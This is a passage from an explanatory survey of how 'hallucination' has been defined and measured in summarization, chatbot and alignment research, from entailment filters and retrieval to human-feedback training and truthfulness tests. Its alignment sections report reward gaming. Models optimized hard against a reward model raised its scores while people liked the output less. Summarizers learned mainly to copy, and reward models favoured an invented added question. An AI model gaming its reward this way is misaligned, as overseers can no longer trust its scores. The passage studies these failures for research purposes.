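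Cao, Dong and Cheung instead kept all the references and used their classifier to penalize only the entities it labelled false. Their strictest version reduced absent entities to 32.8 percent and raised the other two scores to 27.3 and 40.8. The share of entities that the classifier labelled true rose from 82.8 to 92.5 percent, but this is weak evidence because the same classifier had supplied the training signal. A filter for unsupported content should remove "Dorn, 58" from the training data, whereas the penalty should not affect it.

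**Selecting by entailment.** For each article, Maynez and colleagues kept whichever of the four systems' summaries had the highest entailment probability. Of the selected summaries, 31.5 percent were faithful, compared with 26.9 percent for the best single system, but ROUGE fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Training the entailment model further on the human annotations raised ROUGE to 37.3 and left faithfulness almost unchanged at 31.7 percent. Selection can only help when at least one candidate is faithful, and most candidates were not. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) applied the same idea to numbers, ranking candidates by whether the article supports their quantities.

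Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, built a model that repairs a finished summary by changing a few keywords. Chen and colleagues also repaired finished summaries, using a program that replaces names and numbers missing from the article with items of the same type from the article. A classifier then chooses among the original and altered versions. To train the classifier, they took reference summaries whose entities all appear in the article and swapped some of these entities to produce false versions.

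The program changed 13.3 percent of BART's summaries. Two experts assessed 95 of the changed ones before and after correction.

| Judgment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Many more summaries became faithful, but over a quarter now had intrinsic hallucinations. The program does worst when the article has no correct replacement. A BART summary gave the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, a number that was not in the article, and the program changed it to 39, which was. If the article about Dorn's bridge mentioned the council's 31 members, the program might turn "Dorn, 58" into "Dorn, 31". The changed summary is worse than the original for a reader who wants the truth, and the error is harder to detect, because a check for numbers missing from the article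 will no longer flag it.

The program also made a valid inference wrong by changing "three" fugitives to "two", because the word "three" did not appear in the article. The FEQA score rose from 22.5 to 25.6 percent on the changed summaries, a statistically significant improvement, but the score does not show that the program had replaced extrinsic errors with intrinsic ones.

**Constraining the decoder.** Other methods intervene while the system is writing. One, called Pinocchio, restricts the decoder to words that the source supports. Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, steer it by entailment instead. For each likely next word, their program quickly completes the sentence, estimates the probability that the article entails the result, and scores the word by

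(1 − α) · P_model + α · P_entail.

A larger α gives the article more influence. With α at zero, all five candidate summaries of one article said that the tennis player Venus Williams had died in a car crash, when another person had died. With α at 0.2, none of the candidates made that claim.

Four people rated the faithfulness of 50 summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. The new method averaged 3.48, ordinary beam search 3.37, a separate correction model 3.32 and Pinocchio 3.21. The new method's gain over ordinary beam search is small, and the other two methods intended to improve faithfulness scored lower than ordinary beam search. The automatic measures did not match the human ratings or one another. On CNN/DailyMail, the new method scored below ordinary beam search on all four automatic measures.

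### Tests of answers from supplied documents

Developers still use this sense of hallucination, because many people give a chatbot a document and want answers from that document alone. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 1,719 such closed-domain tasks. Each task contains a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens on a subject such as law, medicine or finance, and an instruction to use only that document. The model may not bring in outside knowledge, even where it conflicts with the document.

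Other language models judge the responses and reject any with even one unsupported informative claim. A model could otherwise get a high score by being vague, so the judges also disqualify responses that say almost nothing, such as a summary of a wind energy report which says wind energy is clean but "has some challenges too".

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the judges and combined the test with others, including one in which models answer factual questions from memory. The results below are percentages and date from December 2025.

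| Model | Answers grounded in the document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Answering from memory and keeping to a document are different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions from memory than its predecessor but did worse at keeping to a document, and o3 knew far more than Claude 4.5 Opus by this measure but was much less faithful. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash led the original version of the test with 83.6 percent. The judges later changed, so the lower scores that followed do not show a decline.

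The judges are also fairly unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses, of which the humans had accepted 252 and rejected 68. The published figures imply that GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 68 responses the humans had rejected, but also 69 of the 252 they had accepted, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 33 of the 68 and 42 of the 252. The test averages the two models' verdicts, which reduces the bias of either one but cannot remove errors they share.

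In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in the suite's tests of memory (78.93 percent) and web search (85.56 percent). Neither test measures faithfulness to a supplied document.

The best-known ranking of models by how often they hallucinate in summaries comes from the company Vectara. Each model summarizes a set of articles, and a classifier scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Lenz, a fact-checking website, quotes a March 2026 rate of 5.5 percent for several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini. *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, gives 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on a newer, harder set of more than 7,700 documents. The two figures may come from different sets of articles, so they cannot be used to rank the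 models.

These rates are far below the 73 to 79 percent that Maynez and colleagues found, but the comparison exaggerates the progress. The earlier systems had learned to imitate the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain information absent from the rest of the article, whereas Vectara instructs models to summarize the text they are given. Its classifier may also miss errors that three human annotators would mark. CodingFleet adds that Claude Opus 4.7 is among the best models at admitting when it doesn't know something, even though it fabricates more than most competitors when summarizing.

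## Dialogue and question answering: false statements about the world

People often ask chatbots questions without providing a source text. If a user asks how old Mayor Dorn is and what her bridge cost, but doesn't paste in the article, the answer can't misreport a document, but it can still be false. If a hallucination is a false statement about the world, "costs 4 million" is a hallucination and "Dorn, 58" is not, the opposite of what a summarization researcher would conclude. Research on chatbots gradually adopted this standard from about 2020.

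### Chatbots that "hallucinate knowledge"

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) describe BlenderBot, a family of chatbots that Facebook trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit discussions. They write that models of this kind "are known to hallucinate knowledge" and can use only the information stored in their parameters. They don't define the phrase, but they evidently mean making false claims, since they later report that their chatbots were easy to goad into factual errors.

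Roller and colleagues tried to solve the problem with retrieval. For each reply that seemed to need facts, a program searched Wikipedia and gave the model one relevant sentence. Raters found the resulting chatbot less engaging. They preferred conversations with the ordinary 2.7-billion-parameter model to those with a rival chatbot, Meena, in 75 percent of comparisons, but preferred a similar model with access to Wikipedia over Meena in only 61 percent. Roller and colleagues think this was likely because the test conversations began with "Hi!" and seldom went deep enough to need facts, and because the model sometimes used facts wrongly or when nobody needed them.

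The same ratings discouraged abstention. Dialogue researchers spoke of an "I don't know" problem, in which chatbots gave too many noncommittal replies, which they faulted as dull. When Roller and colleagues forced replies to be at least 20 tokens long, raters found the result more engaging in 83 percent of comparisons. The researchers acknowledged that shorter replies are less likely to expose a chatbot's failings. Longer replies also leave more room for false claims, which engagement ratings may not reflect.

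### Retrieval as the cure

Some of the same researchers then focused on false claims. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) describe hallucination as producing plausible but factually incorrect statements. They cite Maynez and colleagues for the problem, although Maynez and colleagues had defined it as a lack of support in a document, whether or not the statement is true. Shuster and colleagues do not comment on this change in definition. Their opening example is a GPT-3 biography of the machine-learning professor Kyunghyun Cho that calls him a former Go champion. Cho himself identified the false statements.

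Their systems search a copy of Wikipedia. One network turns the conversation so far, x, into a vector, and another does the same for each passage, z. The closer the match between the two vectors, the more weight p(z | x) the passage receives. The system adds each of the best few passages to the conversation and passes the result to a model that writes the reply y. This is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, and it has two main versions:

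RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) Πₜ p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) = Πₜ Σ_z p(z | x) p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

RAG-Sequence scores the whole reply with each passage separately, then adds up the scores. RAG-Token combines the passages at each token, so a sentence can take a name from one passage and a date from another. A third design, FiD-RAG, encodes the passages separately but lets the decoder use all of them together.

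Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies on topics absent from the training conversations. They marked a reply as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas. The figures are percentages, and a reply could contain both correct and incorrect information.

| System | Passages | Hallucination | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
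| BART without retrieval | 0 | 68.2 | 34.1 | 85.5 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6 | 94.9 | 71.2 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0 | 93.2 | 77.4 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9 | 96.1 | 78.0 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

Even in a small sample with in-house raters, a fall from 68.2 to 7.9 percent is strong evidence that retrieval helped. (The paper's summary describes the reduction as "over 60%", which is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 88 percent.) The effect on engagement is less clear. Shuster and colleagues call the loss slight, but RAG-Sequence lost 14 points.

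Extra passages increased hallucination, which the researchers had not expected. They note that RAG-Token is prone to hallucination because it blends passages, but that can't be the whole explanation, since FiD-RAG also combines passages and had the lowest hallucination rate of all when it used five.

Shuster and colleagues defined hallucination as false statements about the world, but they measured it partly by agreement with a source. Beside each reply, their raters saw the passage that a human speaker had used at that point in the conversation and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the reply. The raters therefore probably judged truth largely by comparing replies with Wikipedia. Knowledge F1, one of the automatic measures, compares them directly by counting the words that a reply shares with the human speaker's passage. With retrieval, BART's score on this measure rose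 from 17.7 to 26.0 out of 100.

### One name for several faults

In 2022 a survey by Ji and colleagues defined hallucination in summarization, dialogue, question answering, translation and data-to-text generation (writing prose from tables, such as basketball scores) as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They let the source vary by task, so that it is the document in summarization, the table in data-to-text, and the earlier conversation or some external text in dialogue. They also noted that researchers tolerate hallucination more in dialogue, where a chatbot has to be engaging as well as faithful.

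The survey found no standard definition of hallucination in question answering, but observed that researchers mostly treat "world knowledge" as the source. This keeps the vocabulary of summarization research, but an answer is then faithful exactly when it is true. The survey recommends distinguishing faithfulness from factuality, and this usage removes the distinction.

The survey also applies the older standard to privacy. Ji and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model prints someone's real phone number from its training data, because the number does not occur in the input. If hallucination means false content, printing a correct phone number is a serious privacy failure but not a hallucination.

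OpenAI separated the two standards again in its documentation for GPT-4 (2023). It used *closed-domain hallucination* for information that a model adds after being told to use only a given text, and *open-domain hallucination* for confident false statements about the world made without reference to such a text. Including "Dorn, 58" in a summary of the article is a closed-domain hallucination, but 58 is a correct answer if the user asks for her age. Repeating the article's wrong price is acceptable in a summary but is an open-domain hallucination if the user asks what the price is.

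A survey by Huang and colleagues (2023) similarly divided hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types, each with subtypes. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the same survey defines hallucination in general as plausible but non-factual content. If so, the definition is narrower than the classification, since "Dorn, 58" in a summary is unfaithful but factual. Another classification distinguishes conflicts with the input, with the context and with facts.

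### Public use after ChatGPT

Companies began using the broader sense in public before ChatGPT. When Meta released BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, news outlets used the word for chatbot errors of almost any kind. In May 2023 OpenAI described hallucination as "a tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty", which also proposes a cause.

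The Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense of "hallucinate" in 2023. Maleki and colleagues report that "hallucinate" became a word of the year and that searches for it on Dictionary.com rose by 46 percent.

People use the word "hallucination" without distinguishing between the two standards. In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT's summary of a legal complaint accused him of embezzlement and bore no resemblance to the actual complaint. The court ruled for OpenAI. An Air Canada chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. People call both errors hallucinations, although the first misdescribes a document and the second misstates a rule.

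### Hard cases for the broad definition

A dialogue system can repeat facts that have gone out of date. One of the systems that Shuster and colleagues tested called the footballer Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco. Henry held that job when they collected their copy of Wikipedia, but had since left. BART without retrieval replied that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. Both replies contain false statements, but a newer copy of Wikipedia would correct only the first system, because the second did not use retrieval.

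A model can also repeat a false source accurately. Suppose a chatbot was trained on the newspaper article about Dorn's bridge and now answers that the bridge cost 4 million euros. The broad definition counts this answer as a hallucination because it is false. But the model didn't invent the figure, so people who use "hallucination" to mean invention would attribute the error to the reporter.

The reverse happens when a model guesses that Dorn is 58 and is right by chance. The answer is not a hallucination under the broad definition, so a test that checks only truth gives the model credit for a lucky guess.

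If a user asks for a story in which Dorn is 63, the age is not an error. Fiction is harder to judge when the user's intention is unclear. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might accept it as true.

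True statements can mislead as well. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives an example from basketball: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue. This definition matches what readers care about, but it makes the label depend on the reader. In one case he describes, people disagreed about whether a claim about a team's "frontcourt" was false, because some took the word to mean two players and others three.

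### Attempts at a single definition

The disagreement that Maleki and colleagues found among definitions has continued. (They had ChatGPT 3.5 extract the key points of the definitions they collected, an odd choice of tool for the subject.)

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in the title. Only 35 percent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

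Two recent proposals try to settle the matter. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a position paper from December 2025, asks researchers to state three things: a reference world W, which fixes what is true for the task; a view, meaning the part of W that the model can see; and a conflict policy P, which determines what prevails when sources disagree. An output y, written in response to an input x, is a hallucination if at least one of its claims c is false:

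T(x, c) = false for some c in C(y).

C(y) is the set of claims in the output, and T labels each claim true, false or unknown according to W and P. The claim "costs 4 million" is true if W is the newspaper article but false if W is the city's records. The proposal's main benefit is that researchers have to say which W they are using before they report a hallucination rate.

The paper claims to cover the earlier definitions, but its formula does not cover all of them. If W is the article, which gives no age for Dorn, then "Dorn, 58" and "Dorn, 63" are both unknown, so neither is a hallucination under the formula. Maynez and colleagues would count both as hallucinations. To recover their definition, a researcher would have to add the rule that anything the article does not support is false.

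The paper also proposes reserving the word for errors in the model's picture of the world, not for cases where training has led a model to sound confident when it is uncertain. But the formula depends only on the output, and "Dorn, 63" is the same output in either case.

Kim and colleagues define hallucination by confidence instead. An answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 63" does not count, because it expresses doubt. To classify a wrong answer, they ask the model the question again using up to 30 paraphrases, different instructions and five settings for how it picks tokens.

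- If any version produces the correct answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. (The name comes from a puzzle about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.)
- If no version produces the correct answer but at least one produces an expression of uncertainty, the case counts as uncertainty and not as hallucination.
- If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a *confabulation*.

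The test is meant to show whether the model has usable knowledge, but a model can pass it with a lucky guess. If a model knows nothing about Dorn and draws each answer independently from forty equally likely ages, the chance that at least one of 30 answers is "58" is 1 − (39/40)³⁰, or about 53 percent. Kim and colleagues recommend low-randomness settings and about ten paraphrases, which should make lucky guesses less common. They are also less likely when a question has many possible answers.

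Under the rule for uncertainty, a confident "Dorn, 63" doesn't count as a hallucination if the model expresses doubt under just one of the other versions and never gives the correct age. But a user who received that answer would have had no warning, which was the reason for treating confident errors separately.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* answers some objections to having one broad term. It argues that banning the word is unrealistic because it is now entrenched. It responds to the objection that different tasks need different engineering by arguing that a common framework helps to predict which remedies will carry over from one task to another. A broad term is also convenient for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, who will want to know about everything in its output that could mislead.

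A single count of hallucinations is a poor guide to which ones matter most, though. Reiter compares two errors in a summary of a medical consultation. If the summary falsely reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife will probably do no harm. A system with more hallucinations may therefore be preferable if fewer of them are dangerous. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) similarly says that researchers have studied how often models hallucinate but have largely neglected how users perceive the results.

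### What counted as a fix

If the fault is false statements, the natural remedies are to give the model more facts or to check what it writes. Retrieval gives it facts by supplying a source, which makes the task resemble summarization again and brings back the same problems. Once a program has found the article about Dorn's bridge, the model may misread it or faithfully repeat its wrong price. If the search also finds the city's records, something has to determine which figure to use. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* adds that retrieval helps little when the model has to work out the answer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

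Researchers may also turn to external knowledge too soon. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues examined, 15 percent concluded that models needed it, but most of those had not tested whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting would remove the error. When Kim and colleagues tested existing methods, they found semantic illusions much easier to correct than confabulations, which remained the hardest even with external knowledge.

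Citations let the reader check a claim if the cited document exists and supports it. Early chatbots often cited documents that didn't exist. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka asked ChatGPT about a made-up phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and it produced an explanation with such plausible references that she checked whether she had accidentally named something real. Galactica, a science model that Meta released in November 2022 and withdrew two days later, cited a nonexistent paper by a real researcher.

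Automatic fact-checking also requires a reference. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark described in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, splits a model's output into small statements and compares each one with external tools or databases. Such a checker can catch "Dorn, 63" if a database lists her age. Otherwise, it has no basis for rejecting "63" or accepting "58".

Researchers also hoped that larger models would hallucinate less, because they can store more facts. Shuster and colleagues concluded that models hallucinate regardless of size. When they added retrieval to three sizes of BlenderBot, the Knowledge F1 score fell from 23.9 for the smallest, with 90 million parameters, to 20.2 for the largest, with 3 billion. They suggest that the largest model may have relied on its fluency instead of the retrieved text. This is weak evidence about today's far larger models, which do know more. But even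 the model with the best FACTS score for answers from memory gives no correct answer to about a fifth of the questions.

More knowledge makes such gaps rarer, but it does not determine how a model responds to one. If neither the model's training data nor a search contains Dorn's age, the useful reply is "I don't know". A model can have an excellent memory and a good search engine without having learned to give that reply.

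## How alignment researchers took up summarization

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI researchers published three papers on summarization. Their main aim was to find a way to train AI systems on human judgment, because they expected future systems to do work that no formula can score.

### A task that people can judge but not define

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, and a system can raise its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, without writing anything better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this by having a model write up to 2,048 summaries of a text and keeping the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the selected summaries, as judged by people, soon stopped rising. Quality peaked later and much higher when a model of human preferences made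 the selection.

Summarization was a convenient task for alignment researchers to practise on because people who have the text in front of them can usually say which of two summaries they prefer, and because mistakes do little harm. Stiennon and colleagues write that when summarization models make up facts, the errors are "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous errors.

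### Models that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They showed paid labelers a text with four candidate summaries and asked which was best. They fitted a reward model r to these choices and used reinforcement learning to increase

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

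where x is the text, y is the summary, π is the model in training and ρ is the model before this training. The right-hand term penalizes summaries that have become far more probable than they were under ρ. It keeps the model close to the kind of output on which r is reliable, and β sets its strength.

The texts were CNN/DailyMail articles and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The labelers' instructions classed a summary as bad if it "includes information that doesn't appear in the text". This rule prohibited what Maynez and colleagues would define a year later as extrinsic hallucination.

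After the model was trained on 60,000 human judgments, labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news. Labelers even slightly preferred the output of a program that simply took the first three sentences of each text to the model's summaries. The model still chose what to copy. Its summaries opened with the post's first three words 28.3 percent of the time overall, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post began with "hi", "ok" or the like.

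The researchers then checked 30 summaries per method and dataset by hand. They counted a summary as accurate if the source text supported everything in it.

| Training after pretraining | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries, then human judgments | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human judgments only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

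(The paper's text gives the copying model's accuracy as 90 and 95 percent, but these counts come to 87 and 97.) The samples are small, and the paper's own authors judged them, but the gap between 26 and 8 is too wide to attribute to chance.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying may have been the easiest way to be accurate. The pretrained model copied some of the time and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying, and nobody had told the labelers to penalize it. This does not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences even to human-written summaries. The second is that, as the researchers suspected, some labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is much faster than checking a paraphrase for accuracy. A researcher and a labeler picked the same summary out of four less than half the time, whereas two researchers agreed about 60 percent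 of the time.

Labelers may have had good reason to prefer the opening sentences of news articles to reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues later examined 143 cases from CNN/DailyMail to understand this preference. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the article's first three sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary on a seven-point scale. Ten of those 20 reference summaries contained information that was not in the article, which looked "totally confabulated" to a labeler. Maynez and colleagues had found the same fault in XSum's BBC summaries.

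### Whether copying is a fix

A model that only copies sentences is nearly perfect by the standard of faithfulness. It will not write "Dorn, 63", "Dorn, 58" or "the council rejected it", because the bridge article contains no such sentences. It may well write "costs 4 million".

A model that only copies sentences from an article can't tell the user that a fact is missing. It can't write "the article does not give her age", for example, because that sentence isn't in the article. A copied sentence can also mislead if the next sentence in the article corrects it. And when a user asks a question without supplying a document, the model has nothing to copy from.

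Ziegler and colleagues had wanted a model that writes its own summaries, and they did not count the "smart copiers" they got as a success. They did see one advantage, truthfulness, which they contrasted with the "lies" of the models that paraphrased. Yet their hand check had tested only whether the text supported the summary, so a model that copied the newspaper's wrong price would count as truthful. By calling this truthfulness, they dropped the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, much as dialogue researchers did.

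### Closer supervision of the labelers

For the next attempt, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and worked much more closely with their labelers. The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time and agreed with the researchers in 77 percent of cases, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent).

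The reward model learned from each comparison by reducing

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)),

where y₁ is the summary that the labeler preferred, y₀ is the other one, and σ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. The formula contains nothing about accuracy. An invented fact lowers a summary's score only to the extent that labelers tend to choose against it.

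Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote longer summaries, which labelers tended to favour, but its figure was still about 65 percent after a correction for length.

Labelers also rated accuracy on a scale of 1 to 7. A summary could score at most 5 if it contained any unsupported or contradictory statement, and at most 4 if the statement was substantial. The models trained on human feedback scored higher for accuracy than those trained by imitation, though their largest gain was in coverage of important content. Copying does not explain the larger model's improvement, since 46.0 percent of its pairs of adjacent words overlapped with the post, compared with 48.9 percent for its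 imitation-trained counterpart.

This is better evidence for human feedback as a remedy than the copying models had provided, but the labelers were not judging accuracy alone. Their instructions listed it third, after whether the summary represents the post well and whether it is clear. In one comparison, the post was by a bride-to-be who was afraid she would cry while trying on wedding dresses. One summary said she had doubts about whether to try them on, which she had not said. The other was accurate but left out most of her worries. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the trade-off, so it shows only that labelers sometimes chose a summary with an unsupported claim.

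The reward models also had weaknesses. The larger one scored a correct summary higher than a version with the people's roles swapped, a kind of intrinsic hallucination, about 97 percent of the time. Added content was harder to detect. The researchers appended "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the invented question higher about two times in three, and the larger one about one time in four. When the researchers optimized a model too hard against an early reward model, the reward scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less.

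### Made-up facts as a symptom of misalignment

Stiennon and colleagues begin their paper by criticizing maximum-likelihood training for not distinguishing important errors, such as "making up facts", from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. They cite the 2020 paper by Maynez and colleagues for "making up facts".

The complaint follows from the training objective. Suppose the bridge article did give Dorn's age, and the human-written summary begins "Mayor Dorn, 58, announced". If the model gives "58" a probability of 0.1 and "63" a higher one, the penalty is 2.3. The penalty is the same if it gives "announced" a probability of 0.1 and "unveiled" a higher one. A reader would mind the wrong age but probably wouldn't notice the different verb.

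Stiennon and colleagues add two more causes, poor training examples and exposure bias, which translation and summarization researchers had already blamed. But they describe the problem differently, as a "misalignment" between the training objective and what people care about, with made-up facts as one example. On this view, cleaning the reference summaries or adding an entailment check treats only one symptom, and the remedy is to train directly on human preferences.

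### Summaries that people cannot easily check

Training a summarizer on human feedback assumes that labelers can spot a bad summary. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used whole books because that assumption fails for them. A labeler needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Alignment researchers call the problem of supervising a model on work that is too long or too difficult for people to check *scalable oversight*.

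The researchers divided the task into steps. A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, has the model summarize the result, and repeats this until a single summary remains. Labelers judge one step at a time, which takes minutes. On 40 popular books from 2020, over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15 percent scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

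The rule for accuracy was that everything in a summary "should faithfully reflect the original passage". Above the lowest level, however, the passage is itself a set of summaries, and labelers were told to judge only against those. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler at the next level would have to accept the proposal as fact. The final summary can therefore be wrong about the book even if every later step is faithful to its input.

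Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original text, but their models could read only short inputs, and the change would have made the labelers' task harder. Their method does, however, let a person trace a doubtful detail down through the levels to the passage it came from. They also asked for uncertainty to be marked in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", so that a summary could express doubt.

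### Helpful, honest and harmless

By late 2021 alignment researchers were working on general assistants and needed a standard that applied to any request. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic define an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant clearly attempts to do what the user asks, and a harmless one avoids offending people and refuses to help with dangerous acts.

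Their definition of honesty requires the assistant to give accurate information, be calibrated, and be honest about its own capabilities and knowledge. Imitating a humble expert is not enough to meet the last requirement, because the model's limits differ from the expert's.

This definition covers faults that comparison with a source or with the world would miss. A lucky guess of "Dorn, 58" is accurate but not honest if the model presents it as knowledge, whereas "Probably in her fifties, but I don't know" is honest. The definition also combines two properties that many researchers keep apart. *Truthfulness* is whether a model's statements are true, and honesty in a narrower sense is whether they match what the model represents as true. "Costs 4 million" may be honest in the narrower sense if the model learned the price from the newspaper, but it is not truthful.

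Askell and colleagues wrote about 50 test questions for each criterion, each with a better and a worse response, and recorded which one the model favoured. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic", since the same models "certainly do fabricate information" in conversation. They thought a likely reason was that whether an answer is honest depends on what the particular model knows, which their test did not take into account. Recognizing the more honest of two written answers is also a different task from writing an honest answer.

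### Falsehoods learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, is the best-known test of truthfulness from this period. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, test for false answers that models learn by imitating people. If many people repeat a misconception, a model that has learned its training data well will repeat it too.

"Costs 4 million" is the only output about Mayor Dorn that fits this description, provided that many websites have copied the newspaper's mistake. "Dorn, 63" doesn't fit because nobody ever wrote it. More training data or a larger model might correct Dorn's age, but could make the widely copied wrong price more probable.

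The 2021 results supported this reasoning. The best model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that asked for helpful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. Its other answers, 42 percent of the total, were both false and informative. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family.

Askell and colleagues point out that *TruthfulQA* was built to make larger models do worse, so that finding doesn't show that larger models make more false statements in general. Within months they had partly undone the trend by training their models to behave as if every conversation began with 14 sample dialogues featuring a polite and accurate assistant. The larger models then seemed to do better than the smaller ones. Putting examples from the test itself in the prompt helped much more. They concluded that the problem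 was probably "not a difficult alignment challenge on its own". If a few examples can change the answers, the models must already have had much of the correct information.

### What connects the two fields

Two alignment papers cited summarization research on made-up facts. Ziegler and colleagues quoted a 2019 summarization paper by Khandelwal and colleagues about a model that "hallucinates facts", and a year later Stiennon and colleagues cited Maynez and colleagues. Researchers in both fields also used the CNN/DailyMail articles.

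Within alignment, a small group of people carried the work from one paper to the next. Ziegler, Stiennon, Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano co-wrote all three OpenAI papers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on the first of them, also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, which reuses OpenAI's comparisons of summaries to test its own preference models. None of the four people who wrote the Maynez paper co-wrote any of these.

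Alignment researchers may have taken the term "hallucination" from summarization research, but this is an inference. They had certainly seen it there by 2019. By 2020, however, dialogue researchers were also writing about chatbots that "hallucinate knowledge", so the term could have come from either field or both. Alignment researchers themselves mostly used other words, such as "making up facts", "lies" and "fabricate".

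## InstructGPT: fabrication as a departure from what the user wants

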